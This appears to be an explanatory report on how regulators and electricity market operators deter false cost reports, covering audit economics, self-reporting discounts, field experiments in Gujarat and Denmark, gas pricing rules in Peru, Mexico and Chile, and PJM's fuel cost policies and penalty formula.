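Suppose an audit costs 1 million and a certificate 300,000. Auditing 24 percent of reports costs an average of 240,000 per report, which is less than the certificate. If the regulator can collect a fine of only 10 million, it has to audit 60 percent of reports, at an average of 600,000 per report, and the certificate is cheaper. So a regulator with weak powers to fine may do better to certify every report, even when certificates are expensive.

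The audit probability also rises with the gain from lying, while the price of a certificate stays the same. Jaag finds that a regulator relying on audits should therefore set a higher charge on the underlying activity than one relying on certificates, even though both methods provide exactly the same information. The higher charge reduces the activity, which leaves less to lie about. Similarly, a cap on reported costs in a power market might reduce the number of audits needed by limiting what a firm can gain from a false report.

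Jaag also considers asking both groups, whose interests conflict, and paying both if their answers agree. If each group expects the other to tell the truth, it gains by telling the truth too. But the groups can also collect the payment by always giving the same answer, whatever the facts. Two firms that serve as each other's benchmark can cheat in much the same way.

The comparison is purely theoretical. It assumes that fines can always be collected and that the certificate and every audit are accurate.

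### When audits make mistakes

Suppose an audit recognises a false report with probability d and wrongly condemns an honest one with probability a. An honest firm can now expect to pay something too, which narrows the advantage of honesty. Lying does not pay if

p ≥ G / (d(G + F) − aF)

With a gain of 10 million, a fine of 40 million, d at 90 percent and a at 10 percent, the regulator has to audit 24.4 percent of firms, compared with 20 percent if audits were perfect. If the fine is only 1 million, the required share rises from 91 percent with perfect audits to 102 percent, so even auditing every firm would not be enough to deter false reports.

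Honest firms bear the rest of the cost. With a fine of 40 million, the regulator audits about 24 of every 100 honest firms and wrongly fines two or three of them. If the policy deters all false reports, every firm it fines is honest. The regulator still has to impose those fines, because otherwise lying would become profitable again.

Very large fines look less attractive once mistaken fines are taken into account. With a fine of 10 million, the regulator has to audit 59 percent of firms, and an honest firm expects to lose 0.59 million to mistaken fines. Raising the fine to 40 million cuts the number of audits by more than half but increases the honest firm's expected loss to 0.98 million. Some honest firms will respond by reporting less than their true cost or spending heavily on paperwork to avoid being fined by mistake.

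A tolerance for small differences between reported and tested values protects honest firms from fines, but it also lets some false reports go unpunished. Suppose tests of a plant's heat rate have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the regulator fines every plant that tests better than it reported, it fines half of the honest plants it tests. If it ignores differences of up to 4 percent, it fines only about 2 percent of them, but a plant that overstates its heat rate by 2 percent avoids a fine five times out of six.

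The regulator does much better if it gives each firm that fails an audit a second, independent one and fines only firms that fail both. The chance of fining an audited honest firm then drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of detecting a lie drops from 90 percent to 81 percent. The regulator has to audit 24.9 percent of firms at least once, barely more than before, and the honest firm's expected loss falls from 0.98 million to about 0.1 million. This works only if the two audits go wrong for different reasons, which they won't if both auditors apply the same disputed definition.

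### What a firm should pay if it confesses

Firms sometimes know that a report they have filed is false. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a firm that comes forward should pay less than one that gets caught, roughly what it would have expected to lose by staying silent.

A firm that gained 10 million from a false report might face a fine of 40 million and a 30 percent chance of detection. Detection would cost it 50 million, the gain plus the fine, so silence costs it 15 million on average. The firm will keep quiet if confessing also costs 50 million, but will confess if it costs 14 million. This discount doesn't encourage lying, because the firm still ends up 4 million worse off than if it had told the truth. Charging only 8 million would encourage lying, because a firm could lie, confess the next day and keep 2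 million.

The regulator gains because it does not have to investigate the firms that confess. It can save the money or use it to audit the firms that don't, which makes staying silent riskier. Firms that dislike risk also prefer a certain payment to an uncertain one with the same average.

In this example, the payment for confessing has to be more than the 10 million a firm gains by lying and less than the 15 million it can expect to lose by staying silent. If the chance of detection were only 5 percent, the expected loss from silence would be 2.5 million, and any payment low enough to attract confessions would leave lying profitable. Leniency can therefore make audits more effective, but it cannot replace them.

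The penalty discount for voluntary correction also has to end when an audit begins. A firm that has been told of an audit is almost certain it will be caught, so the regulator learns little from its confession that it wouldn't have found anyway. A penalty that rises with each month of delay gives firms a reason to come forward early.

Honest mistakes need the same treatment. Suppose a generator discovers that it has used an outdated heat rate for two years and has collected too much. If correcting the error brings the full fine, the generator has an incentive to keep using the old figure. The mistake then becomes a misreport, because the firm now knows the figure is wrong. For a large firm, the fine may not be the main worry. A confession can also bring lawsuits from customers and closer scrutiny of its other reports, and a discount on the fine doesn't reduce those risks.

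### Who pays the auditor

Many regulators leave audits to private companies that the regulated firms choose and pay. An auditor who depends on a firm for next year's business has a reason to write what the firm wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in Gujarat, in western India.

Since 1996, high-polluting plants there have had to file a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 at a typical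 textile plant, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 small and medium plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
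- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The discrepancy was most striking for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors' reports were plainly false, since the measurements did not depend on any disputed definition.

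Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit companies working under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the plant did not choose or pay them, so the change did not come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had also shown that it would use those penalties by cutting off water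 or electricity at about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Better audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator had never acted on them.

The reform made reports more accurate, but some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still placed 39 percent of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14 percent. The reform also did not significantly change how many plants filed an audit. Each year, roughly a quarter to a third of the plants in both groups filed none. Some had closed or had a claim to be exempt, while others took the risk of not filing.

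The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The Gujarat reform depended on several conditions that are missing when a regulator oversees a handful of large firms. The Gujarat regulator could draw on dozens of audit companies, and a second team could repeat a measurement days later with standard equipment. A regulator of a few highly technical firms may find only two or three qualified auditors, all of whom hope to work for those firms in future. Assigning auditors at random does little when there are so few, and there may be no cheap measurement to repeat.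 Five firms would also be too few for a comparable trial. The conflict of interest would be at least as strong, though, because large clients are worth more to an auditor. The Gujarat results therefore give good reason to distrust auditors whom such firms choose and pay, but less reason to expect the same reform to work.

### When someone else reports the same number

A Danish tax experiment tested a way of catching false reports that needs hardly any audits. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. A random half received a thorough audit and the rest received none. The following year, some people in both groups received letters warning that they might be audited.

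The auditors could separate income that third parties report to the tax authority from income that only the taxpayer reports. Employers report wages and banks report interest, but for other income, such as earnings from self-employment, the authority often has only the taxpayer's word. In an earlier version of the study, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) put evasion at 37 percent of self-reported income and 0.3 percent of income that third parties also reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 0.2 to 0.9 percent for the individual categories of income that third parties report.

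The deterrence condition helps to explain the gap. Someone who hides 100 of income at a tax rate of 50 percent gains 50. If the penalty is 50 on top of the unpaid tax, hiding the income stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 50 percent. No tax authority can audit half the population every year. But if an employer has already reported the 100, a computer can compare the two figures, and the chance of detection is close to 100 percent without an audit.

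Audits deterred people from underreporting income that no third party reported. People whom the tax authority had audited declared more self-employment and similar income the next year, and so did people who received a warning letter. The letter had a larger effect when it announced a higher chance of an audit. Kleven and colleagues found no such effect on income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

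The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not the kind of income people had. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap between 37 and 0.3 percent. The figures also include only evasion the auditors found.

The principle applies to large firms better than the numbers do. A fuel supplier's invoice or a cloud company's usage record can serve the same purpose as an employer's report, as long as the supplier has no stake in what the firm reports. A large firm can weaken this check by buying from its own subsidiaries or running its own data centres. Opportunity costs also don't appear on any supplier's invoice.

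Warning letters may also work differently on sophisticated taxpayers. A large company often expects an audit every year, so a letter announcing one gives it no new information. It cares about whether the auditors can prove anything. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in the US state of Minnesota, which Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001). Letters promising a close examination led people with low and middle incomes to declare more, but those with high incomes declared less than similar people who had received no letter. Slemrod and his co-authors suggested that wealthy taxpayers saw the coming audit as a negotiation and opened with a low offer.

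## Reported fuel costs in Latin American electricity markets

In a cost-based electricity market, a gas supplier's invoice can show that a plant owner invented a fuel price. But a genuine invoice doesn't help when the fuel is worth more or less to the owner than the invoiced price, as has happened in Peru and Chile.

### From an invoice to a reported cost

By the 20th of each month, the owner of a gas plant in Peru sends the system operator, COES, a form listing the prices on the previous month's invoices for gas, pipeline transport and local distribution. COES adds the three together and checks the calculation within five days, and the owner has three days to answer any objections. COES then multiplies the total by the amount of gas the plant burns per unit of electricity. The resulting cost applies from the first of the next month, according to SNI's *Modifican el Procedimiento Técnico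 del COES N° 31* (2021), a legal bulletin from a Peruvian industry association.

Suppose the gas costs $2.00 per million BTU, transport $0.80 and distribution $0.20. A plant that burns 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour then has a fuel cost of $24 per megawatt-hour (8 × $3.00). COES adds costs such as maintenance and puts the plant in the merit order.

If an owner misses the deadline or leaves an objection unanswered, COES keeps the previous month's figure. This can reward late reporting, because an owner whose gas has just become cheaper, and whose plant often sets the market price, may prefer the old figure. The rule is stricter for new plants. Until the owner files, COES uses the highest gas price that Osinergmin, the energy regulator, recognises when it sets tariffs.

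Mexico's operator, CENACE, calculates power plants' costs from international fuel prices instead of invoices. Every day, plant owners submit offers with up to eleven price steps. CENACE rejects offers outside a 10 percent band around its calculated costs, then sets an hourly price at each of almost 2,500 points on the grid. For large hydro plants, CENACE itself estimates the value of the stored water. McRae warns that governments may press operators to keep such estimates low before a drought.

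An owner who can pass on whatever its invoices show has little reason to bargain, but it can't negotiate an international benchmark upwards. The American evidence on coal and gas purchases comes from Steve Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015). As McRae summarises it, the prices that plants paid for coal, which had no public benchmark, fell much more after deregulation than the prices they paid for gas.

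### The evidence from Mexico

Mexico began reforming its electricity market in 2014 and split up the state monopoly, CFE. Five new generating companies each received between 11 and 14 percent of the country's capacity, and the government still owns all five. The government intended cost-based offers to last only until more competition developed.

McRae's simulation added 1,000 pesos per megawatt-hour to the reported cost of one CFE Generation III plant, an increase that the 10 percent band would normally prevent. If the plant's real cost was no higher than the market price of 2,523 pesos, the band would have allowed an increase of at most about 250 pesos. To add 1,000, the owner would have to change the figures that CENACE uses in its own calculation.

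An owner can raise a plant's calculated cost by switching fuels. Some plants can burn gas, fuel oil or diesel, and CENACE's formula gives a higher cost for a more expensive fuel. In a market with free bids, the owner would buy the cheapest fuel, because its bid doesn't have to reflect what it paid. In a cost-based market, an owner of many plants might burn expensive fuel in one of them to raise the price that all the others receive. Its report would be accurate, but the extra spending on fuel would be wasted. McRae therefore thinks that market power can do more damage in a cost-based market than in one with free bids, where a high price mostly moves money from buyers to sellers.

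To see whether firms used such opportunities, McRae calculated how much the price would rise in each hour of 2018 if a firm cut its output by 1 percent. For CFE Generation III the average was 6.4 pesos, or 0.4 percent of the average market price. The highest value for any firm was 148 pesos, or 9.4 percent. He then compared prices in hours when the firms had more ability to raise the price with prices in hours when they had less, controlling for demand, fuel prices and the time of day and year.

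The difference was small. When the firms' power over the price was one standard deviation higher, the price was about 20 pesos higher, compared with an average of 1,579, and the firms' own offers were nearly 10 pesos higher. CFE Generation I and II offered higher prices when they had more power over the price, while CFE Generation IV offered lower ones. The other two firms, including CFE Generation III, the firm in the simulation, showed no clear relationship.

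Even the increases may have occurred without misreporting. When a rival's cheap plant breaks down, the remaining firms have to run more expensive plants and also gain more power over the price, so their offers and market power rise together. McRae's paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't identify any individual false report. At most, it provides weak evidence that some firms raised their reported costs when they could move the price.

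### Why Peruvian plants reported a gas price of zero

Before Peru asked for monthly invoices, a 2000 decree let the owners of gas plants declare their own gas price once a year. These declarations were supposed to reveal the opportunity cost of the gas, but by the late 2010s owners were declaring zero or close to it.

They did this mainly because of their contracts. Most of their gas came from one project, Camisea, through one pipeline. Owners had to pay for about 59 percent of the gas they had contracted whether they took it or not, and they could not resell it. To qualify for capacity payments, which pay a plant for being available, they also had to reserve pipeline space and pay for it even when it was empty. Peru also had far more generating capacity than it needed, almost 13,000 megawatts for a peak demand of 6,700.

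Suppose a plant owner has already paid $2,400 for enough gas to produce 100 megawatt-hours. If the market price is $10 per megawatt-hour, running the plant earns $1,000 and leaving it idle earns nothing. The plant would stay idle if the owner reported the contract cost of $24 per megawatt-hour, so the owner could recover part of the money by reporting zero. But every other owner with surplus gas has the same reason to report zero, and the market price falls for all of them. The price was expected to average about $10 until at least 2020.

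Generators sell power to distributors and large customers under long-term contracts, as well as on the spot market. A low market price benefited generators that had to buy extra power to fulfil their contracts, but those that sold much of their output on the spot market lost money.

Consumers didn't get the full benefit of the low price either, because they had to top up the income of many wind, solar and small hydro plants to a guaranteed level. A wind farm with a guaranteed price of $50 needs a top-up of $26 when the market price is $24, but $40 when it is $10. The top-ups cost consumers an estimated $185 million in 2018, some of which they would have paid even without the zero declarations.

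Peruvian owners gained by reporting low costs, so an operator that audited only reports of high ones would never have looked at these declarations.

### Whether zero was the true cost

If owners must pay for gas whether or not they use it, and can't resell it or save it for later, burning it costs nothing extra and they can honestly report a fuel cost of zero. This was less clear in Peru, where many contracts gave owners 6 to 18 months, depending on the contract, to take gas they had paid for but not used. If an owner expected to need that gas later, burning it now had an opportunity cost, just as releasing water from a dam does.

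Owners who used more than the contractual minimum also had to pay for each additional unit. The plants' total gas use, averaged over six months, was above the minimum for most of 2015 to 2018, which suggests that a declared fuel cost of zero was too low for at least some of the gas. But the plants may have used that much because their owners declared zero, and the total doesn't show which companies exceeded their own minimum.

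The annual declaration allowed only one figure, and no single figure could have been right for all the gas. With a contract price of $2, the true supply cost was zero up to the contract minimum and $2 above it. That cost could also change during the year, since gas plants run less when rain fills the hydro reservoirs. The owners declared the figure that got their plants running, which looks more like choosing a favourable definition than stating a falsehood. It would be a clear misreport if an owner declared zero knowing that it would burn far more than its minimum all year. Proving this would require the owner's contracts, gas use and forecasts.

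Zero could also be the true cost of gas to a plant's owner but not to the country. Excess gas was worthless to the owner partly because the contracts prohibited resale, but gas that an inefficient plant burned could have stayed in the ground for later use. Peruvian gas plants needed between 7.7 and 13.1 million BTU to produce a megawatt-hour. At a gas price of $3 per million BTU, fuel costs range from about $23 to $39 per megawatt-hour, so the grid operator can run the most efficient plants first. At a price of zero, every plant has a fuel cost of zero, and the operator can't use fuel costs to rank them.

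### Peru's minimum price and the return to invoices

In December 2017 the government set a minimum for the declared price, equal to the price of gas at the well multiplied by the share of supply that was not under take-or-pay. An owner who paid $2 and had to pay for 75 percent of its gas whether or not it used it could declare no less than $0.50. This minimum is an average that counts the take-or-pay gas as free and the rest at full price. But if the owner can't save unused gas for later, the next unit the plant burns costs either nothing or $2.

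The Supreme Court annulled the minimum on 3 December 2019 and told the government to follow an earlier decree, which had promised new rules on gas prices. The energy ministry received the judgment only in August 2020. *Decreto Supremo que establece disposiciones para la determinación del precio del gas* (2020), the decree that followed, gives the details and was published in the official gazette, El Peruano. The ministry then relied on a 1993 regulation that requires owners to support their fuel prices with a report, and it ordered COES to draft new procedures. Osinergmin approved the monthly invoice rule in May 2021. Carlos Gálvez Pinillos, a former head of Peru's mining and energy association, describes a years-long dispute over whether owners should declare an audited figure or could declare an unaudited one.

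Invoices are easier to verify, but they can overstate the cost of running a plant. If an owner has only reserved pipeline space, COES counts the full tariff for that space as part of the gas price, although the owner pays it even when the plant is idle. An owner with surplus gas may therefore have to report $3 for fuel that costs almost nothing to burn. The plant may then stand idle while another plant burns fuel that could have been saved. The owner has not misreported anything, because the rule prescribes the number.

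Osinergmin has had to keep filling gaps in the procedure. It clarified the transport price in 2021 and the distribution price in 2022. In *Modificación del Procedimiento Técnico del COES Nº 31* (2024), it explained that it was replacing the whole text because the old version had no method for a plant that burns several fuels at once, or for fuel that an owner moves between its own plants.

Even hydro plants have a running cost to report, because sediment in the water wears out their turbines. Osinergmin considered having owners submit 15 days of daily sediment measurements each week. Some plants keep no daily records, so it instead proposed a minimum of two measurements from the last seven days of operation.

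In March 2026, after a disruption to the gas supply, payments for energy traded through Peru's system operator passed 510 million soles (about $150 million), compared with an average of 101 million over the previous three years (Lardizabal 2026, *Peru energy crisis sends power costs soaring, reviving renewables debate*). The gas shortage is enough to explain the jump, so the jump is weak evidence about the effect of the invoice rule.

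### Chile's rule for surplus gas

Chile's gas plants face a similar problem with liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship. Buyers usually sign long-term take-or-pay contracts, according to CentroCompetencia's *Nueva Norma Tecnica del GNL* (2023). Under the rules Munoz and colleagues described in 2017, a plant owner with surplus gas could ask the operator to treat the gas as having zero cost, which moved the plant up the merit order.

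The three-plant example shows when this rule helps. Demand is 150 megawatts. Hydro costs $5 and coal costs $30. The gas plant has a contract price of $50 and enough surplus gas to run at full capacity. The table shows how much more the plant owners pay in total than they would if the operator knew the real cost of burning the gas.

| What the owner can do with the surplus gas | Real cost per megawatt-hour | Extra cost if the operator uses $50 | Extra cost if the operator uses zero |
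|---|---|---|---|
| Resell it for the equivalent of $27 | $27 | $150 an hour | $1,100 an hour |
| Leave it and pay a $20 penalty | −$20 | $3,750 an hour | None |

If the owner can resell the gas, the operator should run the hydro plant at full capacity and use gas for the remaining 50 megawatts. A reported cost of zero puts gas ahead of hydro, so the gas plant generates another 50 megawatt-hours, burning fuel worth $27 per megawatt-hour to save water worth $5 per megawatt-hour. If nobody will buy the gas, its true cost is below zero, but a reported cost of zero still puts the plants in the right order.

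The operator can choose the better rule only if it knows whether the owner has a buyer for the gas. An owner who would rather run the plant may misreport by leaving a resale offer out of its request.

Chile's energy commission (CNE) has studied the problem for more than a decade. CNE (2015) compared a market run only on declared fuel costs with one in which the operator has full information about the available gas. CNE's *Norma Técnica de Coordinación y Operación* (2023) includes a chapter on how thermal plant owners must declare their costs. According to CentroCompetencia, the treatment of imported gas changed in 2023 for the second time in three years.

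### Costs that no invoice shows

Munoz and colleagues argue that surplus gas is one case of a more general problem. In their example, a 30-megawatt plant burns $1,000 of fuel at each start and can start only a limited number of times. If the operator sees only the fuel cost, it may use one of those starts on the wrong day.

Suppose power sells for $100 per megawatt-hour for four hours today and will sell for $200 for four hours next week. After running costs of $70 per megawatt-hour and $1,000 of fuel for the start, the plant earns $2,600 if it runs today and $14,600 if it waits. Today's price covers the plant's fuel, so an operator that considers only fuel costs starts it now and earns $12,000 less than it would by waiting.

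To calculate every plant's opportunity cost, the operator would need information about the markets for gas, emission permits and renewable energy certificates, as well as forecasts of power prices. Munoz and colleagues conclude that this is far beyond an operator's normal responsibilities.

An auditor can't tell from a single outcome whether a forecast was honest. If an owner puts the chance of a $200 price at 80 percent and the price stays low, the owner may still have been honest. But if the owner made the same forecast 100 times and the high price came only 30 times, the auditor would have good reason to suspect exaggeration. This test requires many similar forecasts, and there are few for plants that rarely start.

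Some rules leave out costs that are easy to measure. Munoz and colleagues report that Chile's operator ignored the carbon tax when it decided which plants to run, although a coal plant owes more tax the more it burns. It also ignored the certificates that renewable plants can sell for each unit they produce. The regulator expected generators to account for both in their long-term contracts. The operator's ranking therefore understated the cost of coal plants and overstated the cost of wind farms, even if their owners reported what the rules required.

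The lowest price a power plant's owner will accept can be well below the running cost an audit would find. In Texas, where owners can bid freely, wind farms received a tax credit of about $30 for each megawatt-hour, so they could pay buyers $29 per megawatt-hour to take their power and still earn about $1. An audit of their expenses would have found a running cost close to zero. In the windy west of the state, prices were negative in 4,445 quarter-hours in 2010.

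### Raising prices by building less

Firms can also raise prices in a cost-based market without misreporting anything. Munoz and colleagues modelled two firms that first decide how much capacity to build and then sell power. In the model, each megawatt of capacity costs $46,000 a year, each megawatt-hour costs $11.80 to produce, and the year has 3,760 busy hours and 5,000 quiet ones.

In the cost-based version, the operator knows the true running cost and the firms have to offer all their capacity. When demand exceeds what all the plants can produce, the price rises until some consumers cut back. The firms build less capacity so that these price rises happen more often. In the version with free bids, they build more capacity but withhold some of it when demand is low.

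| | Audited costs | Free bids | Ideal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per firm | 504 MW | 603 MW | 904 MW |
| Price in busy hours | $124.0 | $99.4 | $24.0 |
| Price in quiet hours | $56.0 | $74.5 | $11.8 |
| Yearly benefit to consumers and firms | $1.21 billion | $1.23 billion | $1.38 billion |

Free bids come out ahead by less than 2 percent. Munoz and colleagues report that the cost-based market does better if the most that consumers would ever buy in quiet hours is 1,200 megawatts instead of 1,400, so the example doesn't show that free bids are better in general. When only two firms decide how much to build, though, it shows that prices would stay far above the ideal level even with perfect audits of running costs.

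Firms can also gain by building the wrong mix of plants. Munoz and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Arellano and Serra in which firms build too many plants that are cheap to build but expensive to run. Those plants then set the price more often, so the firms earn more from their plants that are cheaper to run.

### Why governments chose audited costs

Latin American governments had good reasons to avoid free bids when they broke up their power monopolies. The markets were small, a few companies owned most of the plants, and weak transmission lines limited competition between regions. Much of the power also came from reservoirs, whose owners can raise prices by holding back water when demand is highest. According to Munoz and colleagues, Paul Joskow and Frank Wolak both thought the governments that avoided free bids had made the right choice.

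In a 2003 study of Chile, Arellano found that Endesa, then the largest owner of hydro plants, would have had strong reasons to do this under free bids. She advised against free bids unless the largest companies split up their plants. In California's badly designed market, the electricity bill had risen by $6.94 billion between the summers of 1999 and 2000, and Severin Borenstein and his co-authors attributed almost 60 percent of the increase to a lack of competition.

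Reservoirs don't always lead to manipulation. The Nordic countries rely heavily on hydro power and allow free bids, and researchers found little sign of it there. Wolak credits public ownership of the generating companies in Norway. That explanation may not apply to Mexico, where the five CFE companies are also public but McRae found signs that some of them may have used their power over prices.

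Munoz and colleagues accept that audited costs may still suit small systems, where a market with free bids and a capable monitor could cost more than it saves. They doubt that audited costs suit growing markets such as Chile's. They prefer the US approach of using cost estimates only when competition is too weak.

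## How the largest US power market checks generators' costs

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Buyers there paid about $40 billion for energy in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, is an independent company that watches for false offers and abuse of market power. Unlike the operators in Peru and Mexico, PJM lets plant owners bid freely most of the time, but it still makes them report their costs.

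### When a cost report replaces a bid

Competition can fail in one area even when the market as a whole has plenty of plants. Say a city needs 300 megawatts and the power lines leading into it can carry only 200. Local plants have to supply the other 100, and a company that owns all of them can set the price.

PJM checks for market power with the three pivotal supplier test. A seller fails if the market could not meet demand without that seller and the two largest other suppliers. PJM then uses the lower of the seller's free bid and its cost-based offer. If an owner bids $200 per megawatt-hour and reports a cost of $30, PJM uses the $30. If the owner reports $60 instead, PJM uses the $60. The cost report therefore matters most when the seller has market power, which is also when a false report is most profitable.

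Owners must file a cost-based offer and may also file a free bid, according to *Fuel Cost Policies Education*, which Romero Luna (2026) presented on the monitor's behalf. The cost-based offer covers the cost of starting the plant, keeping it running at no output, and producing each further megawatt-hour. Owners can include fuel, maintenance, emission allowances and opportunity costs. The components that FERC, the federal energy regulator, told PJM to list also include a "ten percent adder", according to FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Compliance Filings and Denying Motion for Clarification* (2019). An offer can therefore exceed the plant's calculated cost without being a misreport.

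### A method agreed in advance

Gas prices change every day, so PJM approves the seller's method for calculating its fuel price rather than each day's fuel cost. The document that sets out this method is called a fuel cost policy. PJM and the monitor can later check any offer against it.

Suppose an owner bought gas last month at $3 per million BTU and the market price today is $5. If the plant burns 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour, its fuel cost per megawatt-hour is $24 at the old price and $40 at today's. PJM accepts either method of costing fuel, or a combination, if it reflects how the owner buys fuel. If the owner could choose each morning, it would pick the method with the higher cost whenever it expected to set the market price. The policy makes the owner choose before it knows which method will pay better.

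The monitor reviews each policy for market power, and PJM decides whether to approve it. According to PJM's *Fuel Cost Policy FAQs* (2020), sellers without an approved policy can report a cost of zero or ask to use a temporary method that multiplies a published fuel price by the plant's fuel use. Sellers must keep the invoices, screenshots, messages or recorded calls that PJM would need to reconstruct an offer.

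Romero Luna says the monitor should be able to recalculate the fuel price afterwards from the data the seller had at the time. This check catches a seller who used the wrong day's price, skipped a step, switched methods without permission or cannot document a quote. It works equally well for lies and clerical errors, because the monitor only has to show that the price does not follow from the method.

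The check is much weaker when the method itself produces a wrong number. A seller can follow its policy exactly and still overstate its cost if the policy uses a poor price index. Checking the fuel price also would not reveal a false figure for the plant's fuel use, which even PJM's temporary method takes from the seller. Opportunity costs depend on forecasts, so an auditor can repeat the calculation without learning whether the owner believed the forecast.

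Omissions are also hard to catch. PJM gives the example of a new pipeline connection that brings a plant cheaper gas. If the owner burns that gas without updating its policy, PJM can cancel the policy at once, but someone first has to find out about the connection.

### The penalty formula

A seller whose cost-based offer breaks its policy or PJM's wider cost rules owes a penalty, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. PJM's *Penalty Provisions*, the rule text put to members in June 2026, give a formula for the basic penalty that amounts to:

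penalty = 1/20 × E × I × (the sum of price × available capacity over the 24 hours of a day)

The price is the market price at the plant's location. E is 0.25 if the seller found the error without prompting and 1 otherwise. I is 0.1 if the error meets none of the rule's criteria for market impact and 1 otherwise. Before any discount, the penalty is 5 percent of what the plant could have earned in a day at full output.

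If the seller keeps submitting the false offer after PJM has told it to stop, or after reporting the error itself, it also owes a daily penalty. PJM calculates this without the two discounts and multiplies it by a factor that starts at 2 and rises by 1 each day up to 15. For a 500-megawatt plant and a constant price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the amounts are:

| Situation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Basic penalty | $24,000 |
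| The seller found the error first | $6,000 |
| The error had no market impact | $2,400 |
| Both | $600 |
| First escalated day | $48,000 |
| Fourteenth escalated day and after | $360,000 a day |

A seller that ignored PJM for 14 days would owe about $2.9 million on top of the basic penalty.

The criteria for market impact are fairly broad. An error counts in full if, for example, the plant ran on the false offer and set the price, or if the seller failed the three pivotal supplier test and PJM did not call on the plant. The second criterion covers owners who keep one plant idle to earn more from their others.

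All of these provisions are in force. FERC's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C* (2026) accepted PJM's latest changes, effective 26 August 2026. The only purpose it mentions is to stop penalties from becoming negative. Power prices can fall below zero, and PJM's *Schedule 2 Penalty Calculations* (2026) acknowledges that under the old wording a negative average price turned the penalty into a credit. At an average price of −$10, the 500-megawatt plant would have received $6,000 for submitting a false offer. *Operating Agreement, Schedule 2 Penalty Formulae Changes* (Kelly, 2026) presented the fix to members, and nobody protested when PJM filed it.

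The discount for harmless errors is older. In December 2019, PJM's members began to support penalties that reflect market impact, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. Its *PJM MRC OKs Revised Fuel-cost Policy* (2020) reports that a senior committee approved a revision two months later, after rejecting a rival proposal that the monitor and state regulators said would create loopholes.

### One average day, however long the error lasted

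The basic penalty covers 24 hours, even if the false offers went on for months. For each hour of the day, PJM averages the price and the plant's capacity over the period of the error, then adds the 24 results. As the rule is written, the length of the error changes the averages but does not multiply the penalty.

Another clause is less clear. It requires PJM to assess penalties until the day after it finds the seller's offers compliant, and for at least one day. This could mean a charge for every day of the error or for only one day, but the one-day reading fits better. The rule already has a separate daily penalty for errors that continue after notice, and PJM told FERC in 2017 that its penalty would run forward from notice, with a minimum of one day. The Electric Power Supply Association, a trade group, objected even to that one day, calling it a retroactive penalty in cases where the seller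 had had no chance to correct its offers. FERC rejected the objection in its *Order on Rehearing* (2019).

On that reading, the basic penalty does little to deter deliberate misreporting. Suppose a false offer raises the price the 500-megawatt plant receives by $2, or 5 percent, in every hour. The owner gains $24,000 a day, and after 30 days has gained $720,000 but still owes only about $24,000. The false offer would be profitable even if detection were certain, because the formula does not take back the gain. The formula also has no term for the size of the error, so overstating a cost by $50 can bring the same penalty as overstating it by $1.

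Because of the averaging, an owner can reduce the penalty by leaving a false offer in place for longer, as long as PJM does not notice it. If the false offer lasts for one day on which the price is $400, the penalty is $240,000. If it continues for another 29 days with the price at $40, the average price falls to $52 and the penalty to $31,200.

Reporting an error cuts the penalty by three-quarters, and the theory of self-reporting recommends this kind of discount. But an owner who corrects its offers without reporting the old error pays the full penalty only if someone finds it. Reporting costs $6,000 for certain, so on the formula alone it is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above one in four. The basic penalty also doesn't grow with delay, so the owner has little reason to hurry.

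The escalating penalty is much stronger. Few owners would keep submitting an offer that costs them $48,000 on the first day after notice and more each day after. The formula gives sellers much more reason to correct errors that PJM has found than to avoid errors that PJM might find later.

### Offers above $1,000

PJM normally checks a cost-based offer after the seller has submitted it, but it has to screen the most expensive offers before using them. Under FERC's Order 831, issued in 2016, a plant can offer energy above $1,000 per megawatt-hour only if PJM has verified that the plant's costs are that high. PJM counts a verified offer as at most $2,000 when it calculates the market price.

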